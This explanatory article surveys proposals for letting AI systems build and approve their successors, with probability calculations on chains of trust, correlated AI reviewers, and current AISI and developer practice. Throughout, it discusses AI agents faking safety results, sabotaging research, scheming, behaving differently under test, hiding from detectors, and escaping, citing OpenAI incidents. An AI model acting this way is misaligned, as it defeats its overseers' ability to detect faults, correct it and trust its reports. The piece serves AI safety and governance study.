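There are good reasons to leave AI's share of the work out of the trigger. Companies would find it hard to measure and easy to understate, and a model can be dangerous whoever wrote its code. But to judge the evidence for a successor's safety, regulators need to know whether the incumbent wrote the training data or the tests, or did the grading. Lawmakers could require companies to list in the model report which models did each of these jobs. The European code already requires signatories to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years,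 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and companies could keep this list with them.

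## Proposals for handing AI development over to AI

Three proposals from AI safety researchers address when a company may let AI approve a new model as well as build it, a question that neither the medical rules nor the frontier AI laws cover. Two describe conditions under which AI systems could take over building and judging their own successors, and the third lists what a company should have in place once AI does most of the development.

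### Passing the buck

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asked how developers might safely "pass the buck" to AI. By his definition, a company has done so once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. This can happen without anyone deciding to do it. A person may still have to approve each release, but if agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, that person could not tell whether the agents had faked the safety results.

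Clymer considers three jobs a company might hand over to an AI. The AI could do all the remaining work on safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), build a more capable successor that takes over from it, or advise the company on whether to trust it with either of those jobs.

By his standard, a company may hand over a job if the agents are more trustworthy than the staff they replace and more capable in every skill the job needs. Staff make mistakes, leak secrets and grow tired of false alarms, so he doesn't assume that keeping them in charge is always safer.

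Capability is the easier condition to test. The agents should outperform staff over several months of internal use. The developer can also leave a year of safety research out of the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it. Trust is harder to establish, because an agent might behave well only until it gets the job. Clymer offers four arguments and would combine them:

- The agents behave safely in tests that resemble the job, and they are not faking.
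- Even if they are misaligned, they check each other so closely that several would have to turn at nearly the same time.
- AI systems under human supervision have already done the equivalent of years of research on whether to hand over, and more research is unlikely to change the answer.
- The agents have incentives to behave, such as rewards for reporting one another. Clymer thinks this gives less assurance than the other three.

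People do most of their work before the handover. They read samples of the supervised research, which the agents must write up so that a reader can check each claim separately. A red team inserts sabotage to see whether the monitors detect it. After the handover, the agents keep testing their own safeguards, and the work pauses if a test shows the safeguards no longer work.

If an agent turns out to be faulty, the others can retrain it, delete it or make it choose a different action. The company would still need its lineage record to find what the agent had already contributed to a successor.

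### A first system that improves the next

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a wider handover, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival projects, and make strategic decisions. The proposal is mainly for a company in a hurry, though it describes rushed deferral as very risky and having more time as far better.

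Redwood Research's main hope for handing AI development over to AI is that the first system doesn't have to be perfect. If that system is aligned, wise and competent enough, it will make its successors more so, and its faults will shrink from one generation to the next. Redwood calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but not about how hard it is for a first system to reach it.

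To qualify, a system must do honest work on tasks whose results nobody can check well, and show good judgment where feedback is poor. A group of people, or an institution run by people, must still be able to correct it. The proposal mostly assumes that other work has already ruled out a system that schemes against its developers or behaves differently because it recognises a test. This is a strong assumption, because recent Claude models often suspect they are being tested.

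Redwood Research would defer to a system only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. A system no smarter than the best human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast.

People could start with partial deference, for instance by continuing to make the strategic decisions until a later system is good enough at them. Redwood Research expects full deference to follow because human work would become too slow, though people would still decide long-term questions such as how to govern the world.

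If a later system has a minor fault, the hope is that the AI systems will find and correct it. But if a system is seriously misaligned under full deference, the company no longer has controls that could contain it. Partial deference is therefore the last stage at which a rollback is realistic, and a company should not rush to leave it.

### Minimum measures

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. Its recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. A group of international scientists had proposed in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but it was unclear what would make such approval meaningful.

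The workshop agreed on two thresholds. A company reaches Threshold One when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should understand in detail how the company trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe. It should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless it has a compelling reason to trust that AI. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

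This threshold is lower than it sounds, because agents roughly meet it if they double the staff's output. Removing the agents would then halve output, while laying off half the staff would reduce it by at most about half, because those who remain keep their agents. Kwa estimates that coding agents more than double an Anthropic researcher's output, which would put the company past Threshold One if the disputed assumption about code quality holds.

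A company reaches Threshold Two when agents could quickly, for example within a year, improve AI to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to do this with fairly little computing power and help from only a handful of people. Before then, the company should be ready to tell its government promptly about such risks, including those it sees only in internal models. Its security should stop well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI itself from taking its most important software.

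People keep the most responsibility under this proposal because they must understand the evidence themselves. When monitors find suspicious activity, the company restricts the agents' access and shuts them down if necessary. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that tampering with the materials of AI development could be hard to notice and hard to reverse. They also estimated in April 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started then would not be ready until after April 2027.

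### Trust as a chain

Clymer's iterated handover and Redwood Research's basin both depend on an argument by induction:

1. People establish that the first model is trustworthy and able to judge its successor.
2. That model approves a successor only if the successor is also trustworthy and able to judge the next one.
3. The successor applies the same rule, and so on.

If every model produces a trustworthy successor, people have to check only the first model, but no handover is certain to succeed. If each handover has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy model, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For 69 in a row, it is about 50%. For ten handovers to have a 99% chance of all succeeding, each one needs to be about 99.9% reliable.

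A company could not confirm even the 99% from experience. It would need about 300 independent handovers without a failure, by the 3/n rule for canary releases, and at five a year these would take 60 years. Any estimate of a handover's reliability therefore has to rest on arguments and tests, which may be wrong in the same way every time.

The calculation so far assumes that a fault, once in the chain, stays there. Suppose instead that at each later handover there is a chance r that somebody finds the fault and repairs it. The probability that the current model is sound then settles at

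r / (0.01 + r)

instead of falling towards zero.

| Chance of repair at each handover | Current model sound after 10 handovers | After 100 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

This is the best argument for the basin. With good error correction, a long chain of handovers is no more dangerous than a short one. Weak correction helps over 100 handovers but makes little difference over the first ten.

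The table covers only whether the latest model is sound. The chance that at least one of the ten models was faulty is still 9.6%, however good the repairs are. If one faulty model can do permanent damage, the company has to prevent faults rather than rely on repairs.

Clymer also argues for small steps, so that each model judges a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Suppose one large jump has a 10% chance of failure. If risk is proportional to the size of the jump, ten steps of a tenth the size each have a 1% risk, and the total is still almost 10%. If risk grows with the square of the size, each step has a 0.1% risk and the total falls to about 1%. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a small push but escapes after a large one. He says he doesn't know whether real models behave like this.

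### When the judge resembles the judged

A successor often shares training methods and some training data with the model that evaluates it, so it may have faults that the evaluating model cannot detect.

Suppose one successor in ten has a serious fault before review, and three AI reviewers each miss 10% of such faults. If the reviewers' errors are independent, all three miss only one fault in 1,000. One handover in 10,000 then goes wrong, and ten handovers in a row succeed about 99.9% of the time.

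Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the faults that each one misses are invisible to every copy. All three then miss about 5% of faults, so one handover in 200 goes wrong and the chance of ten successes falls to about 95%. Increasing the number of copies from three to thirty would not improve this. If later generations inherit the blind spot, they won't repair these faults either, so the row without repair applies.

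Similarity between the builder and the checker is dangerous because a fault then gets past both. Similarity between handovers can reduce the overall risk. If all ten used the same method and always succeeded or failed together, the chance that they all succeed would be 99%, instead of 90% if they were independent.

Clymer recognises this and requires that the agents' failures be no more closely linked to each other than to those of the people they replace. He also warns that a single idea could spread through a population of copies and change their values. He proposes training the agents on different data and in different ways, and limiting what they can say to each other. Current practice is far from this. When Anthropic had Mythos 5 reviewed by its predecessor, the predecessor wrote as though it were the model under assessment.

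Adding a second reviewer from another model family should help, but the company needs to measure how much. It could plant 200 faults and give them to both reviewers. If each reviewer misses 20 and the misses are independent, both should miss about two of the same faults. If both miss 15 of the same faults, the second reviewer reduces the number of missed faults only from 20 to 15. The test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, so the real overlap may be greater.

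### When people cannot check the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, objected to Clymer's proposal. He argued that people can't train an AI to give good advice on alignment if they can't tell good advice from bad. He imagined a foundation whose staff wrongly believed that advanced AI was decades away, and whose judges gave prizes to essays that reassured them. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to be reassuring.

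Clymer replied that developers can judge how an AI reasons even when they can't judge its conclusions. They would train it to revise its views in response to evidence as careful people do, and then let it work for much longer than people could. He accepts that this fails if the AI is faking, and thinks detecting faking is the main problem left for people to solve.

Another commenter pointed out that training a model against a detector may only teach it to hide better, and the developer might not notice. Clymer suggested using a second detector to check whether training against the first had really removed the behaviour. This is sound in principle, and similar to keeping some incidents out of training for a final test. But the second detector also becomes less independent each time the developer adjusts the training in response to it.

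People who read only samples of the work can easily miss sabotage. If agents finish 10,000 tasks a day and people read 200 of them at random, they have about a 10% chance of opening at least one of five sabotaged tasks. They would still have to recognise the sabotage. AI monitors can direct people to suspicious work, but people then depend on an AI to choose what they read.

Another objection is that many short pieces of good work don't always add up to a good long one. Clymer had imagined that several copies of an AI that can work for three months could together produce what one could do in six. A commenter replied that some work has to happen in sequence, and that a system of safe parts isn't necessarily safe as a whole. Clymer conceded that this scheme was probably poor, but expected AI systems to find better methods.

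Redwood Research proposes handing AI development over early, while the AI is close to the level of human experts. This seems the most practical approach, because people can still check a fair amount of the AI's work at that stage. However, it protects only the first handover. Every later one depends on the earlier AIs having built trustworthy successors.

### The cost of delay

All these checks take time, and a company that spends longer on them may lose its lead to one that spends less. Redwood Research measures this burden as the extra effort needed for alignment and judgment to keep up with capability. That effort might be negligible, or it might be ten times the work on capability.

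Suppose an advance takes one month of capability work and two more months of work to keep the system safe to defer to. A rival that skips the safety work finishes in one month, so a company that does it needs a two-month lead to avoid being overtaken. A Redwood Research author guesses that, after a good start, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. This is one person's judgment about systems that do not yet exist, and a company should not use it to decide how much time to allow.

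The AI systems might also give their developers more time by arranging agreements, promoting new laws or sabotaging foreign adversaries. Sabotage could start a conflict, so governments should make that decision, not a company's AI.

Agreements between rivals would deal with the problem more directly. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop shared guidelines and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Without verification, a company that slows down has to trust that its rivals are doing the same.

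### What AISI wants and what developers have adopted

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent for developers. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most capable systems, especially now that risks emerge earlier, during development. AISI does not want to impose requirements, but hopes to work with developers to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

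In a later publication in November, AISI warned that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. In another in December, it added that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. If they do, the chance of finding and repairing a fault will fall as the chain of trust gets longer. In the table above, that chance is constant.

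AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists several gaps in the current approach, including independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment and training, and the power to stop.

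Developers have adopted some of the proposed measures, often after incidents of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies it studied set capability thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons or automated AI research. New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the European code require developers to plan for risks from internal use of their models, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

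| Proposed measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitor internal agents | Anthropic covers most internal use; OpenAI monitors its agents too, but has had gaps |
| Be able to shut agents down | OpenAI has a central halt |
| Tell governments about risks from internal models | Partly a legal duty |
| Prevent models from escaping | Incomplete, as OpenAI's incidents in July and September showed |
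| Have staff understand the safety-critical details | Doubtful at Anthropic, where human code review is a bottleneck |
| Rely on AI to judge safety evidence only with a compelling reason | Anthropic already uses AI to monitor, audit and grade its models |
| Full deference to AI | Not adopted; people still set priorities and judge results |

Anthropic's use of AI judges is a form of partial deference. It is debatable whether the company has a compelling reason to trust these judges, since its audits have missed some planted faults and the judges are often versions of Claude themselves.

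Outside tests could provide better evidence. In April 2026 AISI reported on its methods for testing whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July it published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors. Both kinds of test are more relevant than a general benchmark for a deployed model that will judge its own successor, because they cover the work the company wants to hand over.
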